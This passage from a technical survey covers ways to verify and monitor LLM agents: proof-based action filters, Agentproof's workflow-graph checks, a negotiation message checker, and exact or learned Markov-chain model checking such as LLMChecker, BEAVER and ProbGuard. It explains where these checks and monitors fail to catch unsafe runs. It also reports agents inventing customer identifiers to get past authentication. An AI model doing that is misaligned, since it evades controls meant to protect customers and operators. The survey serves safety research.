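The proof goes step by step, beginning with the program in a safe state. Whatever action the model returns, the program either carries it out within the policy or does nothing, and the next state is also safe. Randomness needs no separate treatment, because each run of a sampling model produces one sequence of actions and the proof covers all sequences.

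This works only for requirements about data the program can read, such as the action, its arguments and the current state. It can therefore cover a limit on payments, but not truthfulness. Every effect on the outside world must also pass through the verified program. If the agent can open a command line that the program doesn't control, the proof doesn't cover what happens there. Moon and Varshney assume that the agent has no way around the program, and they leave faults in the operating system to other defences. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

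Replacing text with a short list of actions also makes the tree of runs much smaller. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) considers an agent with ten permitted capabilities and one extra symbol for everything else. This agent has about 210 million possible sequences of eight calls, few enough for a computer to search.

Other work makes equally weak assumptions about the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model write programs but runs only those that pass a type check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee about information flow for every agent written in a small programming language, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

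### How Agentproof reads and checks a workflow

Many developers build agents with frameworks in which they declare the steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads this workflow graph from the framework and checks it before deployment.

Agentproof supports four frameworks, which store the graph differently. In LangGraph, developers add the steps and moves explicitly. CrewAI keeps a list of tasks and a setting for their order, AutoGen derives the order from the speakers in a group chat, and Google ADK nests agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all four into one format, in which each node has a kind (such as model call, tool, router or human step) and each tool node lists its tools.

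The graph contains no probabilities. Wherever a model or router picks the next step, Agentproof treats every outgoing edge as possible. If the extraction is correct, the paths through the graph therefore include every run the agent could produce. The tool checks that:

- a run can reach every exit from the entry;
- a run can reach some exit from every node it might visit;
- every node other than an exit has an outgoing edge;
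- every edge out of a router has the label "conditional";
- the graph contains a human step;
- every tool node names its tools.

A stricter version of the human-step check takes a list of sensitive tools. Agentproof deletes all human steps from the graph and searches from the entry. If the search can still reach a sensitive tool, some path avoids human review, and Agentproof prints that path.

Developers can also write seven forms of rules about the order of events. Agentproof turns each rule into a small automaton that reads the events of a run and enters a "violated" state if the run breaks the rule. It then searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, which covers every path without listing each one.

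The paper's example of a deployment-approval policy, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, uses one of these forms and is easy to misread because it puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton, as the paper defines it, reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before the approval, so a run that deploys once without approval and then stops would pass. A developer who wants to require approval before deployment needs the stricter human-step check.

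### What the evaluation found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. They included typical mistakes on purpose, so the results show what it can detect but not how common such mistakes are.

The tool found all the structural defects planted in five workflows. In an email workflow, for example, the drafting step was not connected to the sending step, so normal-priority emails stopped at drafting without warning. In another workflow, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever with no way to reach the exit.

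Ten workflows had no human step. The team counts one of these as a false alarm and reports a precision of 0.75, which implies that only three were clear violations and the other six were debatable. This part of the evaluation used the simpler check, so the other eight workflows have a human step somewhere, but it may not come before a sensitive tool.

The team also wrote 15 rules about the order of events and compared the graph search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found one violation that the random runs missed. The structural checks are fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

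The extraction step is weaker. It recovered all nodes and edges in 27 small test cases, but these were simplified versions of real workflows. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would therefore mistake a step called "manager_approval" for a model call and raise a false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the tool could count a model call named "humanize_reply" as human review and miss a path that no human approves.

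### Approved writes and endless runs

Suppose the program around the records agent refuses any unapproved write to the database. Its variable *approved* starts as false. A person's approval sets it to true, and each write sets it back to false. The requirement is that every write was approved.

There are only three cases to check. If the model requests a write, the program performs it when *approved* is true and refuses when *approved* is false. If the model returns anything else, no write happens. The requirement therefore holds on every path, whatever the model outputs and whoever wrote its prompt. The approval has to apply to one exact change, or the model could get approval for one change and submit another. It also has to arrive through a channel that the model can't write to.

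Agentproof's stricter check wouldn't establish this by itself. A job could pass a human step, write, return to *working* and write again. The check would succeed because every path to the write passes through the human step at some point, even though nobody approved the second write. The graph also doesn't record whether the person said yes.

The workflow does not meet the requirement that every run ends, because an arbitrary model could cause an error, choose to retry, and repeat this forever. Agentproof would still pass the workflow because an exit is always reachable, even though a run may never take it.

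With the records agent's probabilities, however, the run ends with probability 1, because endless retrying has probability zero, as in the earlier CTL example. The run still doesn't end on every path.

This gap doesn't arise for the approval requirement, because any unapproved write would happen after a finite number of steps. When every move has a positive probability, every finite path does too, and a requirement that fails on one of them can't hold with probability 1. A run that never ends, however, can have probability zero because it takes infinitely many steps.

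In a Markov chain with finitely many states, a run ends with probability 1 if an exit is reachable from every state it might visit, whatever the exact probabilities, as long as they are positive and fixed. Agentproof's reachability check doesn't prove the same for every agent, because a language model's chance of leaving a loop may fall as its transcript fills up with failed attempts. If the chance of ending is 1/4 on the first lap, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the run continues forever with probability 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2.

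An engineer can avoid the problem by adding a counter that sends the job to a person at the third error. Every path in the four-state model then ends, as long as the person answers. However, the counter hardly makes the agent safer. If the agent retries after the first two errors, the probability of damage from the start is 0.0216, compared with 0.0217 without the counter.

### Checking messages between negotiating agents

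When agents belong to different companies, there may be no one who has a graph of the whole system, but a program can still check the messages the agents exchange. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed such a checker for Agent2Agent, a standard Google announced in 2025 for communication between agents.

Albayaydh and Zhao's framework adds rules for particular kinds of negotiation. In bargaining, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can move the deadline. In a sealed-bid auction, only the auctioneer may see the bids before the close. The checker sits between the agents and returns to the sender any message that breaks a rule. It flags messages that are legal but odd, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, but still delivers them. If the checker works correctly and the agents have no other channel, every delivered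 message follows the rules, whatever the models write. Albayaydh and Zhao tested how the checker affects outcomes but didn't prove that it is correct.

In the bargaining test, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400, whereas splitting both goods evenly gives 300. The team ran 30 negotiations for each model in each condition. The last two columns cover only negotiations that the software counted as agreements.

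| Model | Condition | Agreement | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules only | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and checker | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules only | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and checker | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

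The gain in agreements is smaller than it looks, because Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations from Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed. The checker had little effect on the average deal. It made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how often the checker rejected a message, so it's unclear whether rejections caused the difference.

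In the auction test, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which bidding one's true value is always optimal. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. All these bids were legal, so checking the message rules can't distinguish the two models.

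A third test, in which three agents divided five tasks, produced one agreement in 24 attempts before the team reached its usage limit. The software also gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so this test doesn't show whether the rules help.

### Strengths and costs

The main advantage of this approach is that it requires no estimate of the model's behaviour. Foster found that changing the order or the labels of the options could change a model's choices, but such effects can't invalidate a proof that covers every output. The proof also remains valid after a model update, whereas frequencies would have to be measured again. The proof needs redoing only if the program, the list of actions or the workflow graph changes.

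This kind of verification doesn't distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones. Both retrying and asking a person can lead to damage, so "damage never happens" fails under either rule. The proof can't show that always asking reduces the probability of damage from 0.0217 to 0.005, so it doesn't help an engineer who can pay for only one improvement decide which to make.

The approach also rejects systems that work well in practice. Agentproof may report a path that the router's conditions would never allow, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Dantas and colleagues raise the broader problem that static checks need a graph fixed in advance, while most deployed agents plan as they go. If a model can call any tool at any time, the graph has an edge to every tool, and the stricter human-step check fails unless the program enforces approval itself.

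Even if a program blocks every forbidden action, the agent may rarely finish its work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking on simulated airline and retail customer service. Blocking stopped up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. The experiment used two small models, and the component that blocked actions was itself a language model that let the last proposal through after three attempts. A verified program would never let a forbidden action through, but the agent would still have to find a permitted way to finish.

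Many of the violations came from agents that invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. A type check wouldn't catch this, because an invented identifier can have the right format. The approval requirement for the records agent has the same weakness, since a person can approve a wrong address.

To prove more, an analyst has to assume more about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that a model step can deliver its promised result whenever its stated preconditions hold, and then checks that the steps fit together. This check can reveal a step that needs information no earlier step supplies. But a proof over arbitrary outputs can't show how often a real model delivers the promised result, because that depends on the probabilities of its outputs.

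## Exact checks with a fixed seed and with a tree of likely tokens

Calculating how likely an agent is to fail requires knowing what its language model does in each situation. If there are few situations, an analyst can query the model in each one and pass its answers to a model checker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this. In another paper the same year, they applied a model checker to the language model's text, token by token. Both methods give exact numbers for a simplified version of the language model. The first removes the randomness by fixing the seed, and the second ignores unlikely tokens.

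### Asking the model about every state

The tool needs a Markov decision process that models the environment, a requirement written in PCTL, and a language model. It also needs an encoder, which turns a state into a prompt, and a parser, which reads an action from the reply.

One of the test problems is the frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with cells numbered row by row from 0 at the top left to 15 at the bottom right. The agent starts in cell 0 and should reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into the holes in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction about a third of the time. Otherwise the agent slides to one side or the other with equal probability. A move off the grid leaves the agent in place.

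The tool starts with cell 0. The encoder writes a prompt that describes the lake and gives the current position. Suppose the model outputs RIGHT. The parser reads the action, and the decision process supplies the possible next states, which are cell 1 if the move succeeds, cell 4 if the agent slides down, and cell 0 if it slides up against the border. Cells 1 and 4 are new, so the tool queries the model for each of them and continues until no new states appear. Each state reached now has one chosen action, so the decision process becomes a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of falling in.

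Each prompt contains the current state and no earlier conversation, so the Markov assumption holds by design. The assumption would be doubtful for an agent with a growing transcript. The method needs only one model call per reachable state, and the frozen lake has at most 17 states (the 16 cells and an end state).

### Results on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the models that companies use in agents today. Besides the frozen lake, the tasks were driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading without going bankrupt. The baselines are neural networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives the probability of failure.

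| Model | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Four of the models did little better on the lake than an agent that moves at random, which would fall in with probability 0.986. The baseline does about as well as any agent trying to reach the frisbee can. Solving the equations for this map shows that the highest possible chance of success is 14/17, or about 0.82.

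Mistral's 0, which looks better than the baseline, probably comes from a strategy that never reaches the frisbee. The paper reports that Mistral's chain had 4 states and 10 transitions. These numbers fit a model that answers UP in every cell, so that the agent never leaves the top row, which has no holes. From cell 0, the agent can stay or slide to cell 1, which gives two transitions. Cells 1 and 2 have three each (stay, left and right), and cell 3 in the corner has two, for a total of 10. This is an inference from the table, because Gross and colleagues don't list the model's actions. However, on this map no other choice of actions keeps the agent within four cells and out of the water.

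The requirement covered only the water, and always moving up satisfies it perfectly. A model checker searching for the strategy with the lowest risk of falling in could return the same strategy. A second requirement, such as reaching the frisbee with probability at least 0.8 (P≥0.8[F frisbee]), would have exposed the problem.

The zeros for the stock market have a similar weakness, because a trader who never buys can't go bankrupt. In the taxi task, two of DeepSeek's answers were invalid. The tool can replace such answers with a default action, so DeepSeek's 0 may partly reflect the default. The taxi comparison is also uneven, since the prompt covers only a trip to the gas station, while the baseline's rewards also depended on carrying passengers.

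Model calls took up most of the running time. DeepSeek, which reasons before it answers, took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of the lake, while Llama took 13 seconds. DeepSeek didn't finish the stock market within the five-hour limit.

### What a fixed seed hides

A language model that samples its answers plays a mixed strategy, but the tool needs one action per state. Gross and colleagues therefore fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

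Suppose a job takes an agent through ten states, visiting each once, and in each state the model chooses a fatal action with probability 0.05. The risk for the whole job is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A fixed seed determines the model's answers in all ten states, so the checker reports a risk of either 0 or 1, never the true figure. If the answers under a randomly chosen seed behave like ten independent draws, the checker reports 0 for about 60 percent of seeds and 1 for the rest. An engineer who happens to check a seed with a reported risk of 0, and then deploys the agent with ordinary sampling, has a proof of safety for an agent that fails in about 40 percent of jobs.

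Averaging over many seeds gives the right answer in this example only because the agent visits each state once. With a fixed seed, an agent that returns to a state repeats its earlier choice. If the records agent tosses a fair coin at every error to choose between retrying and asking, fixing the seed makes it toss once per job and reuse the result. Averaging over seeds then gives a damage probability of 0.0134 instead of the true 0.0130.

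The gap is small here because few jobs have two errors, but it can be much larger when an agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent has to dismiss a pop-up window that reappears unchanged whenever it presses the wrong button, and it picks the right button half the time. If it samples afresh on each attempt, it will eventually get past the window. With a fixed seed, it presses the same button every time, so for half the seeds it never gets past.

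The better solution is to put the model's action probabilities into the Markov chain. In the ten-state example, each state would then lead to failure with probability 0.05, and the checker would return the correct 40 percent. Gross and Spieker had already done this for reinforcement-learning agents. They couldn't do it here because Ollama, the program that ran the language models, didn't provide token probabilities.

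Checking an agent with a fixed seed is fine if the deployed agent uses the same seed. For a problem as small as the frozen lake, the engineer could save the 17 answers in a table and run the agent from it without calling the model again. But an agent that reads customers' messages meets too many different prompts for a table, so its engineer has to rely on the model to give the same answer to the same prompt. The model may not do this even with the randomness turned off.

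### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

Token scores can change slightly depending on how the server batches requests, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains what causes this variation and how to remove it.

The same request can get different token scores because the server processes it in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. For small batches, the software splits its sums into more pieces to keep all the graphics processor's cores busy, and this changes the order of addition. A popular explanation is instead that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds up their results in that order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculation of token scores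 normally contains no operations of this kind. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice computes exactly the same scores. A customer can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the output seems to vary at random.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

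These two phrases mean the same thing, but an agent's runs could split between two actions instead. If an agent took a fatal action in 8 of 1,000 runs, the risk would be 0.008 per run, even though its owner believes that it always does the same thing.

The lab then replaced the server's calculation routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines and 26 seconds with the standard ones.

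### How far reproducible inference has come

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models on servers, now offer modes based on this idea. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how reproducible these modes are. They call a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give token scores that match to the last bit.

The team varied the batch, how the server split long prompts, and whether it processed a text all at once or generated it token by token. It also compared scores computed from scratch with scores that reused stored results from an earlier request. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave matching scores in every comparison. The fourth, a version of SGLang's deterministic mode, gave matching scores in 3 of 384 comparisons between processing a text all at once and generating it token by token.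 With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every test.

A mismatch in the last bit usually won't change the chosen token. The test of stored results is still relevant to agents, because an agent sends its growing transcript back to the model at every step. The server may have kept its earlier calculations or deleted them to free memory, and on Gemma the scores could depend on which it did.

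Qin and colleagues also built their own inference program, Vosti, which fixes the order of every sum in advance. They used automated provers to show that a request's scores depend only on its own text, assuming the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Vosti's results also matched in all 5,488 test comparisons. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than either program's default mode.

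Speed is the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which adding one request that needed determinism to a batch forced every other request onto the slower routines and reduced throughput by 56 percent. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), the alternative proposed in *LLM-42* is to generate text with the fast routines, check it afterwards, and go back if it differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines but gives them batches of a fixed shape, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

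An analyst who can't get a reproducible server can still allow for numerical variation in the formal model. Where two actions are nearly tied, the analyst can leave the choice open and have the model checker use the worse one. This works well for replies of one or two words. If the language model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, a near-tie can occur anywhere in that text and lead to a different argument.

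Even when outputs are perfectly reproducible, a check covers only the exact prompts it used. Foster's models often changed their choices when the prompt listed the options in a different order, and a deterministic server would reproduce each of those choices.

### Turning the text itself into a Markov chain

If token probabilities are available, the analyst doesn't need to fix the seed. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that treats the tree of possible texts as a Markov chain. Each state is the complete text so far, and the tree ends after a set number of tokens, L.

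The full tree would be far too large, so LLMChecker keeps only the most likely tokens. At each state, it adds possible next tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a single end state that represents all the dropped continuations.

Suppose α is 0.9, k is 5, and the next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. LLMChecker keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.95, and sends the remaining 0.05 to the end state. If k were 2, it would keep only the first two, with a total probability of 0.85, and send 0.15 to the end state.

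This works because language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens. Across 153 sample prompts, the Gemma models' three most likely tokens had a combined probability of more than 0.9 on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total.

PCTL formulas refer to facts about states, so the user also supplies a function that assigns a number to each text. The function might count male and female words, score the sentiment from −100 to 100, measure readability, or compare the text with a protected one. The user can then write a formula for, say, the probability that the text eventually contains more male words than female ones, and Storm computes that probability.

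### What LLMChecker found

Gross and colleagues computed the probability that the five tokens following "The player won because" would lean towards male or female words. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.0365 for male words and 0.0030 for female words. The other models with a measurable difference also leaned towards male words, but with smaller probabilities.

A test for copyright violations gave the models the opening "Lolita, light of my life,". Gemma 7B produced a continuation very close to the original with probability 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma 2B. Replacing "player" in the earlier sentence with a synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" also changed the probability of male words considerably.

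The paper describes Llama 2's continuations of "The exam was" as mostly negative, but its table gives a higher probability for clearly positive text (0.01) than for clearly negative text (0.003).

These calculations take a lot of computation. For a text of only five new tokens, the tree for Mistral had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check.

### How much probability the tree leaves out

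The team describes its results as exact only for the bounded process, meaning the tree after the cuts. To draw conclusions about the real model, we need to know how much probability the cuts removed.

If the cap k never applies, every state keeps at least a share α of the probability that reaches it, so after L tokens the tree retains at least α^L. With α = 0.9 and ten tokens, this is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so the tree may have lost almost two thirds of the probability. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

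| Threshold α | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.107 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.951 |

If the cap limits how many tokens are kept, there is no such guarantee. For example, if a model gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.001 each, the five tokens kept with k = 5 have a total probability of only 0.005.

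Let p be the probability of some event in the retained part of the tree, and d the total probability of the discarded part. Since all, some or none of the discarded texts might contain the event, its true probability lies between p and p + d. If the cap never takes effect, d is at most 1 − α^L. It may be much smaller, because the last token kept at a state usually takes the total above α. One more query on the same Markov chain computes d, which is the probability of reaching one of the special end states.

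Gross and colleagues don't report d, which weakens their comparisons between models. The table below lists some of their results. For each one, it gives the minimum probability the tree must have retained if the cap had no effect.

| Event | α, k, L | Reported probability | Least retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male words after "The player won because" | 0.8, 15, 5 | Mistral 7B 0.0365; Gemma 2B 0.0020 | 0.328 |
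| Near-copy of *Lolita* | 0.9, 5, 5 | Gemma 7B 0.33; Gemma 2B 0.06 | 0.590 |
| Positive text after "The exam was" | 0.9, 5, 4 | Gemma 7B 0.10; Llama 2 7B 0.01 | 0.656 |
| Readable throughout, after "Our story" | 0.6, 3, 10 | Gemma 2B 0.0158; Llama 2 7B 0.0000 | 0.006 |

In the *Lolita* test, the guarantee allows a true probability of up to 0.74 for Gemma 7B and up to 0.47 for Gemma 2B. The two ranges overlap, so the reported numbers alone don't prove that the larger model is more likely to copy the book. The difference may well be real, but proving it would require a tighter bound on the discarded probability than the guarantee gives.

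The readability result is even weaker. Text counts as readable only if its score stays above a set threshold at every step, and the end state for ignored continuations counts as a failure. (If it counted as a success, Llama 2's result couldn't be zero.) The reported probability therefore can't exceed the retained probability, which might be 0.006 or lower. Llama 2 spreads its probability over more tokens than Gemma does, so keeping only three tokens per step loses more of it. That alone could explain why Gemma scored higher.

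A result can look stable without being tightly bounded, as one test with Gemma 2B and two new tokens shows. Raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, but the probability of male words only rose from 0.004 to 0.005. The larger tree has fewer than 32,000 states, so the cap had no effect on it, and with α = 0.9 it retained at least 0.81 of the total probability. The true probability of male words could therefore still be as high as 0.195.

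### From an interval for the text to an interval for the agent

Suppose the model in the records agent replies to an error with a short sentence, and the parser reads that sentence as either "retry" or "ask a person". An analyst builds the token tree for this reply. Sentences that lead to a retry have a total probability of 0.28, those that lead to asking have 0.62, and the tree discards the remaining 0.10. The probability r of a retry is therefore between 0.28 and 0.38.

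With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of damage from the error state satisfies

e = r(0.8w + 0.2) + (1 − r) · 0.05, where w = 0.1e

Solving for e gives e = (0.05 + 0.15r) / (1 − 0.08r). Because e rises with r, only the two ends of the interval need checking. From the start of a job, the probability of damage is 0.0094 if r is 0.28 and 0.0110 if r is 0.38.

The requirement that damage have a probability of at most 0.015 therefore holds, even though the analyst left a tenth of the possible replies unexplored. A limit of 0.01 is undecided because it holds only if r is at most about 0.316, so the analyst has to explore more of the discarded replies to decide it. Treating the choice between retrying and asking as fully open would have given a range of 0.0050 to 0.0217 for the probability of damage, which settles neither requirement.

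### Exploring the likeliest texts first

LLMChecker applies the same threshold everywhere, which wastes effort. Ignoring a tenth of the continuations of a text with probability 0.5 loses 0.05 of the total probability, while ignoring a tenth of the continuations of a text with probability 0.001 loses only 0.0001, so it makes sense to explore only the more likely text further.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports the interval directly. Its tool, which has the same name, always picks the most likely unresolved text. A test program checks whether the text meets the requirement if it is complete; otherwise, one model call supplies the probabilities of all its continuations. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts that passed, and the upper bound adds the probability of all unresolved texts. Both bounds are always valid, so the analyst can stop at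 any time.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text per model call can resolve all texts above a given probability in fewer calls than this order needs. But the remaining texts can have a large total probability, even when each one is unlikely. In the tests on toxic language, BEAVER usually stopped when every unresolved text had a probability of at most 0.001, but the average gap between the bounds was still at least 0.2 for each of the five models.

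The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability of a non-toxic reply was between 0.022 and 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 0.684 and 0.908 for Qwen3 4B. These intervals don't overlap, so Qwen3 4B was more likely on average to give a non-toxic reply, at least for this set of prompts and this test of toxicity. Checking each prompt took about two minutes for replies of up to 32 tokens.

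The team compared BEAVER with a method that draws replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, BEAVER showed 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky in the toxicity test. The comparison favours BEAVER, because most evaluators who sample replies instead count the failures, which gives a useful estimate sooner, though the estimate holds only with a stated level of confidence.

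The two approaches can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of adversarial prompts and ran BEAVER on each. In a privacy test, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that for at least 42 percent of the prompts in the full set, each model had more than a 10 percent chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection.

### Limits for agents

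A 32-token reply can hold a tool name and a few arguments, so a token tree can supply the action probabilities for some agents. But many agents write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act. The probability of an action is then a sum over every sequence of reasoning that could lead to it, and a tree cannot cover all of those sequences.

As a compromise, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning of two reasoning models at random and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed. In a test of secure programming, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure. Reading the reasoning would therefore have been a poor substitute for checking the answer.

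The LLMChecker and BEAVER experiments also use temperature 1, and their results don't carry over to other settings. Both need the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. An analyst who receives only text has to estimate the probabilities from recorded runs.

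## Learning a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs

Even if a language model returns only text, an analyst can run the agent many times, count how often it moves from one situation to another, and use the frequencies as the probabilities of a Markov chain. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro²Guard*, built a monitor that intervenes in an agent's run when such a chain predicts trouble. They later revised the paper and renamed the tool ProbGuard.

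### How ProbGuard builds and uses its chain

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must never leave the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on. Three yes/no facts describe the situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least T. Each feasible combination of answers is one state of the chain. In the dangerous state, the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for at least T.

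ProbGuard replaces each observation in the recorded runs with its state and counts the moves between states. It then estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

P(i → j) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + α · v_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the number of recorded moves out of i, and v_i is the number of distinct moves out of i that the domain's rules allow. The small constant α gives a nonzero probability to possible moves that never occurred in the recordings, a technique called Laplace smoothing. Impossible moves, such as a broken cup becoming whole, keep probability zero.

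For each state, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent never reaches the dangerous state from there. During a job, ProbGuard compares the value for the current state with a threshold. Suppose the kitchen robot's estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86. ProbGuard lets the robot continue if the threshold is 0.7, which Wang and Sun give as an example, but intervenes if the user requires 0.9. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action such as slowing a car, or add a prompt with an explanation of the risk and an instruction to reconsider.

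An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which such a warning comes before any rule is broken. The danger is that the agent will run a microwave with a fork inside, and the user accepts a risk of at most 0.05. The learned chain estimates the risk at 0.04 when the task begins and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave, so ProbGuard intervenes before the agent switches it on.

### When the recordings contain no accident

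Smoothing matters most for rare events, and with few recordings it can determine the answer. Suppose the records agent always retries, so that a job ends in damage with probability 0.0217, and an analyst records 30 jobs. There is a 52 percent chance that none of them ends in damage. For example, the recordings might contain three errors, each followed by a successful retry.

Without smoothing, the learned chain gives damage a probability of zero. With a smoothing constant of α = 1, it gives 0.0252, which is close to the true value. With α = 0.1, it gives 0.0032, about a seventh of the true value. The data are the same in all three cases, so the estimate with α = 1 is close only by luck. If a monitor's threshold lay between these estimates, whether it intervened would depend on α, which has nothing to do with the agent.

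### What the guarantee covers

Wang and Sun prove that their learning procedure is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe and p̂ the value computed from the learned chain. For a chosen error ε and a chosen failure probability δ, the theorem states that

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the recorded runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, at least 95 percent of possible sets of recordings would give an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. The theorem covers properties about reaching a state or always avoiding one. It relies on several assumptions:

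- the recorded runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution of tasks and environments;
- over the chosen states, the agent really behaves like a Markov chain with fixed probabilities;
- the rules about possible moves don't exclude any move the agent can make;
- recording continues until the analyst has seen enough moves out of every state.

The proof bounds the error in each move probability, then uses a quantity called the conditioning number, B, to bound how much those errors can grow when PRISM combines them. If every move probability is accurate to within ε/B, the final answer is accurate to within ε. In the household tests, B ranged from 1 to 481. When B is 481, keeping the answer accurate to within 0.1 requires move probabilities accurate to within about 0.0002.

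For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Sun calculate that the household chains need between 530 and 100,000 runs, but their experiments used 30. In the driving tests, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time and the moves that matter are extremely rare. For these tests, they dropped smoothing and used a weaker guarantee about a single property, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs, still far more than 30. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of the experiments, which show only how well the monitor worked on the tested tasks.

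Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is large compared with the margins the monitor acts on. If the estimate is 0.86, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.96, so the robot in the kitchen may or may not meet a requirement of 0.9. The theorem bounds the error in a probability, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as bounding the accuracy of the monitor's warnings. A monitor with perfect probabilities can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too strict.

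### The household experiment

The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked in a simulated home on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark for household agents. The temperature was zero, so most of the variation between recordings of the same task probably came from the simulation. The table gives the share of runs that entered an unsafe state and the share that completed the task. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold. The figures for AgentSpec, the same research group's monitor with handwritten rules, come from the earlier version of the paper, which has the same results for the unmonitored agent.

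| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% |
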